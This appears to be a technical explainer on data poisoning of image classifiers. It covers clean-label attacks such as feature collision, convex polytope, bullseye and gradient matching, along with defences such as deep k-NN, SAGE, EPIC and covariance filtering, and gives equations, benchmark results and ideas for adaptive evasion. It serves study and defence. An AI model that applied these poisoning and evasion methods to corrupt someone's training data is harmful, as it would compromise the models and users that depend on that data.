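In the synthetic example, BayesClean filtered out the poison even when it made up 30% of the training set. On the real datasets, it was competitive with the other defences at low poison levels and better than most of them when the poison level exceeded 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, also did well, except on house prices. For neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, although defences sometimes increased the error.

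BayesClean still relies on a model fitted to the poisoned data. In the tests, it discarded anything more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. In the single-number example, the same interval around μ removes all the poison but also 63% of the clean values. Because the interval is centred on the poisoned estimate of 0.20, the remaining clean values have a mean of 0.18, so the defender recovers very little. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested BayesClean against the same attacks as the other defences, but not against an adaptive attack designed to stay inside its interval.

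## Correctly labelled images that collide with a target in feature space

The attacks described so far only had to get poison past a sanitizer. When people label or check the training data, the attacker needs a clean-label poison, a poisoned example whose label a human would judge correct. The attacker doesn't need to control the labelling. They can post a slightly altered photograph of a frog online and wait for someone to collect it and label it "frog".

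A poison can be clean-label, an inlier, or both. A sanitizer that measures distances in feature space may discard an altered photograph labelled "frog" even though people still see a frog in it. The same sanitizer will keep a photograph of a fish labelled "dog", which a person would reject, if the network's features place it near the dogs.

Human checks are unreliable too. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that altered an image's features but not its label. However, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found visible distortions in images from several attacks described as clean-label, and one picture of a cat had become unrecognisable.

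### One poison against a frozen network

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used clean-label poison for a targeted attack. The attacker chooses a target x_t, an image that the model will see after training and that the attacker cannot alter. They also choose a base image x_b from the class they want the model to assign to the target. They then look for an image x that minimises

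‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where f(x) is the feature vector the network computes for x. The first term draws the features of x towards those of the target. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image, so that people still give it the base image's label, and β sets the balance between the two. Both terms can be small at once because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the features. This is a feature collision: the poison looks like one class and has the features of another.

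The collision takes effect when the victim trains on the poison. In the simplest case, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes all its layers except the last, and trains the last layer for a new task. That layer is a linear classifier on the features. If training puts the poison on the base class's side of the boundary, and the poison is farther from the boundary than from the target in feature space, the target must be on that side too. The target is not in the training data, so training does not correct the error.

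Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task. They attacked each of 1,099 test images separately, adding one poison and retraining the last layer each time. All of the attacks succeeded, compared with 57% of Koh and Liang's, and the median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. The attack still succeeded every time when each pixel could change by at most 2, a difference that people can hardly see.

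The single poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, but test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The network has 2,048 features and the training set has only 1,801 images, so there are probably many directions in which the clean images hardly vary. By the influence formula, a point can move the weights far in these directions, and this misclassifies few ordinary images.

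The large number of features also helps explain the perfect success rate. With more weights than training images, the last layer can fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attacks on frozen networks won't generally succeed every time.

### Training every layer

The attack is much harder when the victim trains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case with a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They used a frog as the base image and an airplane as the target. Before retraining, the poison and the target had almost the same features. Retraining moved the poison back among the frogs and left the target among the airplanes.

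When every layer is trained, the network can fit the poison by correcting the flaw in its earlier layers that made this frog look like an airplane, rather than by rotating the last layer's boundary. The correction separates the poison from the target in feature space, so the attack fails.

Shafahi and colleagues got around this by using about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, and blending a faint copy of the target into each one at 20% or 30% opacity. The network then had trouble finding features that separated all the poisons from the target. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training data, they got a bird classified as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the airplanes the clean model had classified least confidently.

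In these attacks, the last layer's boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree. Training moved the poisons back among the images of their labelled class, and the target moved with them. The method seems to need the overlay, the feature collision and more than one base image, since in a test on one airplane the attack failed when any of the three was missing.

The overlay makes the poison easier to notice. It is hard to see in many of the dog images, but Shafahi and colleagues admit that the frog images containing a faint airplane don't always look natural.

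### Features from before or after training

When the network is frozen, an image's features don't change, so the poison stays near the target and far from most images that share its label. A feature-space filter that compares each image with its labelled class therefore has a chance of finding it.

If the victim trains every layer, the poison's position in feature space depends on which version of the network computes the features. A network that hasn't been trained on the poison places it near the target, but training on it moves it among the images with the same label, where a sphere sanitizer would give it an ordinary score. The trained network also fits the poison well, so a loss sanitizer would keep it. A defender who trains on all the data and then filters with that network would therefore miss the poison.

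This is another problem with premise (3), that scores stay reliable when the defender computes them from poisoned data. Moving a class centre requires a substantial share of the data, but here 0.1% was enough because training changed the features. The defender needs an extractor trained without the poison, such as a pretrained network from a trusted source.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's feature extractor. Two networks trained separately compute different features, so a poison that collides with the target in one may lie far from it in the other. (Collision mostly fails when the victim trains from random weights, since there is no fixed extractor to aim at.)

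An attacker can train several substitute networks and look for an image that collides with the target in all of them. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found two drawbacks to this approach. Each network adds hundreds or thousands of feature values to match, and matching them tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poison. Even if the poison collides with the target in every substitute network, it may not do so in the victim's.

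An attacker can surround the target with several poisons instead of placing one close to it. Suppose the target is at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space, and the attacker places poisons labelled "ship" at (0, 4) and (0, −4). Any straight boundary that puts both poisons on the ship side also puts the target there, because the target lies between them. A single poison at (1, 0) is much closer to the target, but a straight boundary can still pass between them.

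In general, the attack works if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A linear classifier's score at the target is then the same weighted average of its scores at the poisons, so if it classifies every poison as a ship, it also classifies the target as a ship. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the region the poisons enclose, some linear classifier fits all the poisons but separates them from the target.

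That region is a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name. The attacker alters several base images, within a limit on pixel changes, so that the polytope is as close as possible to the target in every substitute network. The target can be in a different part of the polytope in each network, which is a much looser requirement than a collision.

Zhu and colleagues tested feature collision and the polytope attack on victims that trained only the last layer, using 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker altered five ship images so that the victim would classify a particular frog as a ship. All eight victim networks had different weights from the attacker's 18 substitutes, and two had architectures that the attacker had not used. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time, while the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the networks. Each pixel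 value could change by up to 25.5, enough to leave visible noise.

The polytope attack almost always failed against victims that trained every layer if the attacker had considered only the last layer's features. Surrounding the target in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% when the victim's architecture matched one of the substitutes.

### Bullseye poisons

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) aims to fix a weakness in the polytope attack. The attacker's objective reaches zero once the target is inside the polytope, so the search stops with the target just inside the edge. A small difference between the substitute and the victim can then put the target outside.

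Aghakhani and colleagues give all the poisons equal weight. With m poisons x₁ to x_m, the attacker minimises

‖f(x_t) − (1/m) Σ f(x_j)‖²

scaled and summed over the substitute networks. This is zero only when the target is at the exact centre of the poisons. The attack is also much faster to compute, because the attacker no longer has to search for the weights. In one comparison with ten poisons, bullseye took 7 minutes per target and succeeded 57.75% of the time, while the original polytope attack took 603 minutes and succeeded 51.25% of the time.

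To check that centring caused the improvement, they tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The attack generally worked better the more equal the weights were, especially against unfamiliar architectures.

Even centred poison depends heavily on the attacker knowing the victim's network. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark in which the attacker has only one network and can change each pixel value by at most 8, and Aghakhani and colleagues extended it to more victims. The victims trained only the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the victim used the attacker's own network, bullseye succeeded in 85% of trials, the convex polytope in 33% and feature collision in 22%. When the victim's network had different weights, none of the three attacks succeeded in more than 10% of trials.

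Ordinary training choices also weaken these attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the original tests, with success rates of 92% for feature collision and 88% for the convex polytope. When they added the random crops and flips used to train most image classifiers, the rates fell to 51% and 19%.

### Filtering by the neighbours' labels

A collided poison lies among images of another class in feature space, so its label usually differs from those of its neighbours. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that uses this difference. The filter finds each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the image if its label differs from the most common label among them.

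The nearest-neighbour sanitizer tested by Koh and colleagues measured only distance, so a tight cluster of poisoned points could evade it. Deep k-NN counts labels, so a cluster can evade it only by outvoting the clean images nearby. With m poisons around the target and k = 2m, each poison has at most m − 1 other poisons among its k nearest neighbours, so at least m + 1 are clean images. If these mostly belong to the target's class, they outvote the poisons.

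Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with extractors that had not been trained on the poison. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Deep k-NN was more accurate than a sphere sanitizer that used the same features:

| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
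| Feature collision | Sphere | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Sphere | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

The sphere's poor result against feature collision is partly due to its threshold. Discarding 1% of a 5,000-image class removes about 50 images, and each attack used 50 poisons, so the filter could have caught them all only if it removed no clean images.

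Deep k-NN is less sensitive to its setting, k. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but k can be well above twice their number and still work. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of images in a class. If k is too large, an ordinary image's neighbourhood includes most of another class, and the filter starts to discard clean data. In their tests, accuracy fell sharply once k exceeded four times the class size.

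Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter against bullseye poisons in a 500-image training set. The required k rose with the number of poisons, as the voting argument predicts:

| k | Attack success, 5 poisons | Attack success, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.25% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 31.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 18 | 0% | 3% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.25% |

At k = 22, the filter discarded about 31 images, ten of them poisoned. A sphere sanitizer had to discard 90 to 100 images to stop the same attack. With 25 poisons, the sphere sanitizer discarded 40% of the data but lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%, because the remaining poisons made up a larger share of the training set.

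The vote fails when there are too few clean images around the target. Peri and colleagues found that the filter became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Copying images in the smaller classes until all classes were the same size fixed this, because each copy adds a vote. Copying can't help if the target belongs to none of the training classes, because the training set then has no images of the target's class to outvote the poison. When Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time at k = 50, although that setting had completely stopped it for CIFAR-10 targets.

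### A weaker detector than it first seemed

Han and colleagues tested deep k-NN again in 2026. The victim trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, and k was the number of images per class. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Attack | Pixel bound | Poisons removed, of 500 | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 16 | 85 | 25% | 10% |
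| Feature collision | 22 | 115 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye | 8 | 65 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye | 16 | 176 | 100% | 0% |
| Bullseye | 22 | 219 | 95% | 10% |

Most of the poison passed the filter, whereas Peri and colleagues reported near-perfect detection. The pixel bound probably explains part of the difference. The earlier collision attack used overlays and had no fixed bound, so it could more easily move an image all the way into another class. With a bound of 8, many poisons probably stay close to their own class, where their neighbours share their label. The filter did catch more poison as the bound rose.

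More surprisingly, the bullseye attack usually failed even though over half of its poisons remained. (The results for feature collision are harder to interpret, because a fall from 15% to 0% is a difference of only three trials.) The geometry of the polytope suggests an explanation. Suppose a linear classifier trained on clean data classifies the target correctly. If it put every poison on the side of their labelled class, it would also put every point between them there, including the target. So at least one poison must be on the target's side of the boundary, which is the wrong side for its label. For an exact bullseye, the poisons' average score equals the target's score, so on average they are as far onto that side as the target is.

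If a filter removes every poison on the target's side of the clean boundary, the remaining poisons no longer surround the target, and the attack loses its guarantee however many are left. Deep k-NN filters by neighbours' labels rather than by the clean boundary, but it should still remove most of the poisons that have crossed that boundary. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Counting detected poisons can therefore understate how effective this filter is. The remaining poison could still cause the target to be misclassified, because the target doesn't have to be surrounded for that to happen. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, deep k-NN only reduced bullseye's success rate from 30% to 20%, and test accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8%.

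Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, finds more of the poison but needs more information. The defender starts with 22 verified images: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. An extractor trained on a separate dataset measures how similar each training image is to these 22. SAGE discards an image if the two confirmed poisons account for at least half the total similarity weight. On CIFAR-10, it removed at least 489 of the 500 collision or bullseye poisons on average, and no attack of either kind succeeded. SAGE discarded at most 2% of the training data.

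The requirement for two confirmed poisons is hard to meet, since a defender may not know that an attack has happened. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them without balancing the classes, SAGE discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

### Changing the features

A defender who trains the extractor can also try to make collisions harder. *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss* (Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan, 2020) adds a term to the training loss that makes each class form a compact Gaussian cluster, far from the others. The defender then discards images whose features are unlikely under their claimed label. Because each cluster has the same spread in every direction, this filter is a sphere sanitizer in feature space, with centres learned before the network was given any poison.

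Yaseen and colleagues made 100 poisons against this network. On MNIST, most of them had much lower likelihoods than clean images, and the pixel changes were easy to see. The study is small, and its CIFAR-10 model had not converged. The idea has remained in use, though. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* mentions recent proposals to widen the gaps between classes during pretraining.

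### An attacker who expects the filter

None of these tests of deep k-NN used an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Aghakhani and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know about the filter, and Han and colleagues ran the attacks with the benchmark's settings. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, warns that once a defence relies on a property of the poison, an attacker can add an objective that suppresses that property.

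An attacker could defeat deep k-NN by adding more poisons close to the existing ones, as Aghakhani and colleagues suggest, until the cluster wins the vote. The voting rule gives a rough estimate of how many poisons this takes. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, k equals the class size, and every neighbour of a poison is either another poison or a clean image from the target's class. The attacker then needs about half as many poisons as there are images in a class, or about 5% of the training set. If the defender doubles k, the attacker needs about 10%. On CIFAR-10, 10% is 5,000 images, compared with the 50 that Shafahi and colleagues used, but in a 500-image training set it is only about 50.

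Han and colleagues describe similar options against SAGE. The attacker could make the poisons less similar to the confirmed poisons or more similar to the verified clean images.

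## Poisons whose gradients imitate a mislabelled target

Feature collision mostly fails when the victim trains a whole network from random weights. The obvious attack on such a victim is to add the target to the training data with the wrong label. Deep networks have enough weights to fit almost any labels, so a network trained on an image of an airplane labelled "frog" will probably classify that image as a frog. However, anyone who checked the labels would reject the image.

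*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) achieved much the same effect without adding the target to the training set. Each training step moves the weights against the average gradient of a batch of images, so an image affects the weights only through its gradient. If a set of slightly altered, correctly labelled frog images has the same combined gradient as the mislabelled airplane, training on the frogs pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the airplane would.

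The proof that an attacker needs only two distinct points to poison a support vector machine used a similar substitution, but the gradients had to match only at the final weights. A deep network can end up with many different weights depending on the course of training, so the poison has to imitate the target's gradients throughout training.

### Matching directions

Let x_t be the target and y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker alters images whose correct label is y′. At weights θ, write

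g_t = ∇ℓ(θ; x_t, y′) for the gradient of the mislabelled target, and

g_p = Σ ∇ℓ(θ; x, y) for the summed gradient of the poisons with their correct labels.

The size of these gradients varies enormously during training, so matching g_t exactly at every stage is infeasible. Geiping and colleagues match only its direction. They change the pixels, within the pixel bound, to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

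The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The objective is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The attacker evaluates the objective at the fixed weights of one network trained on clean data. The gradients cover every layer of the network, whereas feature collision uses only the features that enter the last layer.

Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the direction of the target's gradient, g_t, so the attack doesn't require any single poison's gradient to resemble it. In a model with three weights, suppose that g_t is (0, 0, 1) and that two poisons have the gradients (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1). Each of these is about 72 degrees away from g_t, but their sum, (0, 0, 2), points in the same direction as g_t.

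### The descent proposition

Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical result on gradient descent to explain why this can work. Write a(θ) for the loss on the mislabelled target, which they call the adversarial loss, and G for the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, poison included. The victim takes a step of size s, from θ to θ − sG. If the gradient of a never changes faster than K times the distance moved, then

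a(θ − sG) ≤ a(θ) − s ∇a·G + ½Ks²‖G‖²

Let φ be the angle between ∇a and G. The middle term is then −s‖∇a‖‖G‖ cos φ, which is negative whenever φ is below 90 degrees. It outweighs the last term if the step is small enough, and the following condition is sufficient:

sK < cos φ × ‖∇a‖ / ‖G‖

Under this condition, a victim who is only trying to reduce the training loss also reduces the loss on the mislabelled target. (The proposition as printed has the ratio of the two gradients upside down, but its proof has it this way round.)

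The second half of the proposition covers the whole of training. If φ stays below a fixed angle smaller than 90 degrees from some step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to zero. The proof assumes training steps about as large as the condition permits. With smaller steps, or if the training loss levels off first, the weights can stop moving before the adversarial loss has fallen far. Even if its gradient does tend to zero, the adversarial loss can remain high.

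The strongest assumption, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gradients stay aligned during training. The attacker has aligned them at one set of trained weights, but the victim starts from random weights and passes through many others. A second gap is that the angle in the proposition involves the gradient of the whole training set, perhaps 99% of it clean, while the attacker has aligned only the poison's part.

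They checked the assumption by measuring the cosine during training. With clean data, the cosine became negative after an early phase, since learning to recognise airplanes makes the network less likely to call the target a frog. With the poison added, the average cosine stayed positive in every epoch (a full pass through the training data). This supports the assumption for the networks they measured, but no theorem establishes when it will hold. It would certainly hold without a limit on pixel changes, because the attacker could turn a frog image into a copy of the target, whose gradient matches at any weights.

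### Looking ahead through training

Earlier the same year, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, had attacked networks trained from scratch by simulating part of the training. Starting from weights θ₀, the attacker takes two training steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned images:

θ₁ = θ₀ − sG(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − sG(θ₁)

The attacker then calculates the adversarial loss at θ₂ and changes the poisons' pixels in the direction that would reduce it. This requires differentiating through both steps, since the pixels affect θ₂ only through the training gradients.

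Real training takes about 100,000 steps, but Huang and colleagues argue that simulating two is enough because the first few capture most of the effect, while each further step adds numerical error. Simulating one long run would also fit the poison to that run's random choices. Poison made with a single simulated network worked badly on new ones, so to make the effect persist, they averaged the adversarial loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. They restarted each network from new random weights when it finished training.

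Gradient matching is similar to MetaPoison with one step and one network, except that it divides out the sizes of the gradients. If the attacker looks only one small step ahead, the adversarial loss becomes roughly a(θ) − s∇a·G. The pixels of the poisons affect only the poisons' own part of G, so reducing this loss means increasing g_t·g_p, the numerator of the cosine. Gradient matching is also much faster. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor, while gradient matching took under four hours.

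### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10, with poison making up 1% of the training images. They chose ten random combinations of target and wrong label, and trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset. An attack succeeded only if the network gave the target the attacker's chosen label.

| Attack | ResNet-18, pixel bound 16 | Six-layer network, pixel bound 32 |
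|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% |
| Bullseye | 3.75% | 79% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% | 52.5% |

The table gives MetaPoison's result on the six-layer network with a bound of 16, where it did better. Bullseye and feature collision worked on the shallow network but almost never on ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. Gradient matching reduced accuracy on other test images by only about 0.1 percentage points.

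Ten targets is a small sample. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues uses 100 targets and a pixel bound of 8, and gradient matching succeeded against ResNet-18 in 45% of trials there. The four earlier attacks in the comparison succeeded in at most 4% of trials on any network when the victim trained from scratch.

Poison made with ResNet-18 transferred unevenly to other architectures. It succeeded 36% of the time against MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, but only 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. When the attacker made the poison with all three kinds of network, it succeeded 49% of the time against ResNet-18, 38% against MobileNet-V2 and 35% against VGG11. The attack therefore seems to work well against VGG11 only if the attacker includes that architecture when making the poison.

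On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with a pixel bound of 8 made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassify the target 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues also attacked a commercial training service whose architecture they didn't know, using 0.1% poison and a much looser bound of 32. The wrong label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

Random crops and flips, which had weakened the collision attacks, also reduced this attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker did not account for them. Success rose to 91% when the attacker applied the same kinds of changes while making the poison. Adding targets while keeping the same 1% of images lowered the success rate per target from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four.

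### Easy and hard targets

Success rates vary widely between targets, which an average does not show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images, trying all nine wrong labels for each and training eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

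Xu and colleagues wanted to predict these differences without running an attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often the networks labelled each test image correctly during training. They then attacked the 50 most consistently correct images in each class and the 50 least consistent, in 72,000 runs altogether. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistent images and 94% on the least consistent ones.

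Some of that gap is unrelated to poisoning. Clean networks gave one car in the inconsistent group its correct label less than 3% of the time. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and wrong label, the clean model already gave the attacker's label. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between consistency and attack success was only −0.14. The measure appears to identify extreme cases but not to rank ordinary ones well, and it showed no consistent pattern on Tiny ImageNet.

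For a second measure, Xu and colleagues start from a clean model and find the smallest single step against the mislabelled target's gradient that makes the model give the target the wrong label. A shorter step suggests an easier attack. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the step was shorter on average for the easiest wrong label than for the hardest, though the two ranges overlapped considerably.

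The 79% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular image. Even an image that clean networks recognise reliably can be vulnerable, since nearly half the attacks on such airplanes succeeded.

### Why filters based on class centres miss the poison

Unlike feature collision, gradient matching doesn't require the poisons to have the target's features. Geiping and colleagues measured distances in the feature space of a network trained on the poison. The poisons lay about as far from the centre of their labelled class as clean images did, and they had not collided with the target.

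The appendix to their paper reports how an outlier filter performed with 4% poison and a pixel bound of 16, averaged over six runs:

| Images discarded | Poisons removed by the filter | Poisons removed by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 400 |

These numbers correspond to discarding 10% and 20% of one 5,000-image class, in which 2,000 images were poisoned. Even after discarding 20%, the defender would have kept more than 1,500 poisons.

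The test was difficult for the filter because poison made up 40% of the class, enough to influence its centre, and the network that computed the features had learned from the poison. The result therefore doesn't show how a sphere filter would perform with trusted features and less poison. Han and colleagues tested deep k-NN, which relies on neighbours' labels, against 500 gradient-matched poisons, or 1% of the training set. It also missed most of them, removing 39 on average at a pixel bound of 16.

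Removing part of the poison at random may also achieve little. In five ImageNet runs, Geiping and colleagues deleted a random half of the victim's training data, clean and poisoned alike, and the attack still succeeded every time. When they deleted 70%, it succeeded in three runs out of five. Random deletion left the poison's share of the data unchanged, so its combined gradient remained just as large relative to that of the clean images.

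### Isolation in gradient space

The attack works through gradients, so a defender might look for unusual gradients instead of unusual features. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) proposes such a defence, called EPIC, based on the observation that most poisons contribute little. The researchers tested subsets of a set of 500 gradient-matched poisons, and the smallest that still made the attack succeed contained only 8% of them, or about 40 images. The attack failed when these images were removed.

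They attribute this to the pixel bound. Around some images, small pixel changes alter the gradient sharply, so the attacker can bring it close to that of the mislabelled target. The gradient changes more smoothly around most images, and the attacker makes little progress there. When the victim trains only the last layer, the attacker has far fewer gradient values to match, and about 90% of the poisons in a bullseye attack were effective.

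During training, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of other images in their class and towards the target's. Each poison starts from a different photograph, and its gradient changes differently. After a few epochs, before the network has learned the wrong label, the gradients of effective poisons resemble neither those of their class nor one another.

EPIC first trains normally for a warm-up period and then repeats the following steps at regular intervals.

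1. Compute an approximate gradient for each image, using only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer.
2. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids, which are images that serve as centres for groups of similar gradients. The choice aims to make the total distance from each image to its nearest medoid as small as possible.
3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid.
4. Discard any medoid that has no image assigned to it except itself.

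For example, suppose each gradient is a single number and a class has the gradients 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 9. With three medoids, the best choice is 0.1, either 5.0 or 5.1, and 9. The medoid at 9 represents only itself, so EPIC discards that image. An image can be isolated like this without having a large loss or lying near the class boundary. In the researchers' tests, discarding the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed more clean data than EPIC did and left many effective poisons behind.

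They tested EPIC on the benchmark's 100 targets with 1% poison, a pixel bound of 8 and 200 epochs of training:

| Medoids, as a share of the data | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

With a pixel bound of 16 and a shorter training run, the attack succeeded against 90% of 20 targets without a defence. EPIC reduced this to 10% with the smallest share of medoids and to zero with the next smallest. Sleeper Agent is a related attack that uses gradient matching to make the network misclassify any image carrying a particular patch. EPIC was less effective against it, reducing its success rate from 79% to 12%.

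Even the lightest setting of this protection lowers accuracy by 2.45 points, which is 245 additional errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The attack it prevents makes the model misclassify one image. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how much more that one error matters than the others.

EPIC comes with a theorem about accuracy. If discarding images changes the training gradient only slightly, and the loss satisfies a condition that makes gradient descent converge, then the loss falls almost as it would on the full data. The theorem doesn't guarantee security, because it doesn't establish that the discarded images include the effective poisons.

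### Poisons that keep each other company

The paper on EPIC assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but its experiments include no adaptive attacks, only poisons made without regard to EPIC. The researchers argue that an attacker would have to produce clusters of effective poisons, and that making their gradients follow similar paths would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack. They think starting from similar photographs wouldn't be enough, because small differences between images can lead to very different gradients. They leave open whether a cleverer choice of photographs would work.

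This argument doesn't cover an attacker who can add images and submits near-copies of a finished poison. In the numerical example, a second image at 9.1 would share a medoid with the one at 9, and EPIC would keep both. A defender could search for duplicates, but in the linear case adding noise to the copies made that search fail. In a deep network, the noise might also separate the copies' gradients, so only an experiment could show whether EPIC would still keep them.

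Han and colleagues retested EPIC in 2026 with 20 targets. At a pixel bound of 16, it reduced the success of gradient matching from 95% to 5%. It also discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, although the original paper had described the loss of clean images as small. The discarded images included only about 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 200.

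That result fits the claim that a few poisons cause most of the attack's effect, since 60 is enough to include all the effective ones. But the defended networks may instead have been trained differently, in a way that weakened the attack and lowered accuracy. In the same tests, deep k-NN discarded only 225 images, yet the attack's success fell from 95% to 10% and test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Losing less than 0.5% of the data should not lower accuracy by nearly five points. The 2022 tests had also found deep k-NN almost useless against gradient matching, with success falling only from 25% to 21%.

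In Han and colleagues' tests, SAGE removed at least 480 of the 500 gradient-matched poisons on average, discarded fewer than 900 images in total and kept the attack's success rate at 5% or less. SAGE relies on the remaining poisons resembling two confirmed ones, whereas EPIC relies on effective poisons being unlike one another. An attacker who varied the poisons to evade SAGE might therefore make them easier for EPIC to find. But SAGE compares features and EPIC compares gradients, so an attacker might be able to vary the features while keeping the gradients similar. None of these papers tests such an attack.

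Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for detection in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, arguing that an attack that works must leave a statistical trace. They show that samples from an effectively poisoned source can't be independent of samples from the clean one, provided that the order of the clean samples carries no information. They use this result to build a test of whether a once-clean source has since been poisoned. The test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing, though this holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Their formal treatment centres on attacks that use a trigger.

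## Detecting poison from many points together

Premise (1) of the defender's argument was that a harmful point must differ from clean data. The attacks described so far refute this for single points, but harmful points may still have to look unusual as a group. In the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian example, the poison raised the variance along its shared axis from 1 to about 284, and a defender who measures variance will notice that. An attacker who keeps the variance low can hardly move the class means.

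### How variance limits the shift

Take a class in which all the poison sits at one location, at distance r from the clean centre. If ε is the poison fraction, poison makes up a share q = ε/(1 + ε) of the class. The poison moves the class mean by

m = qr

and adds to the variance along its direction an amount

v = q(1 − q)r²

Since q/(1 − q) equals ε, squaring the first expression gives m² = q²r² = εv, and therefore

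m = √(εv)

In the Gaussian example, v is 283 and ε is 0.03, which gives the shift of 2.91 found earlier. If the attacker can add a variance of only 1, the shift falls to √0.03, or 0.17. The error rate then rises from 2.28% to 2.32%, compared with 12.9% under the original poison.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d, so a limit on variance permits the same shift of 0.17 in 100 dimensions or 100,000. A sphere sanitizer, however, has to admit points at a distance of about √d, so the shift it permits grows with d.

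Spreading the poisoned points out doesn't help the attacker. The formula then applies to their average position, and their spread around it adds variance without moving the mean. Using several directions doesn't help either, because the class mean still moves in one overall direction, where the limit also applies. The bound therefore covers every attack that stays within the variance limit, even those designed with full knowledge of the defence.

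### Filtering on covariance

A covariance filter applies this limit to each class by repeating four steps.

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the points.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most.
3. Stop if the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, discard the points with the highest scores, and start again.

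The covariance filter treats unusually high variance as a sign of poison, whereas the singular-value sanitizer treats it as normal.

In the version with a theoretical guarantee, the defender picks a random threshold between zero and the highest score and discards every point that scores above it. A point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the Gaussian example, each poisoned point scores about 9,400, while clean points average about 9.5. Poison makes up 3% of the points but 97% of the total score, so the filter removes the poison and very few clean points.

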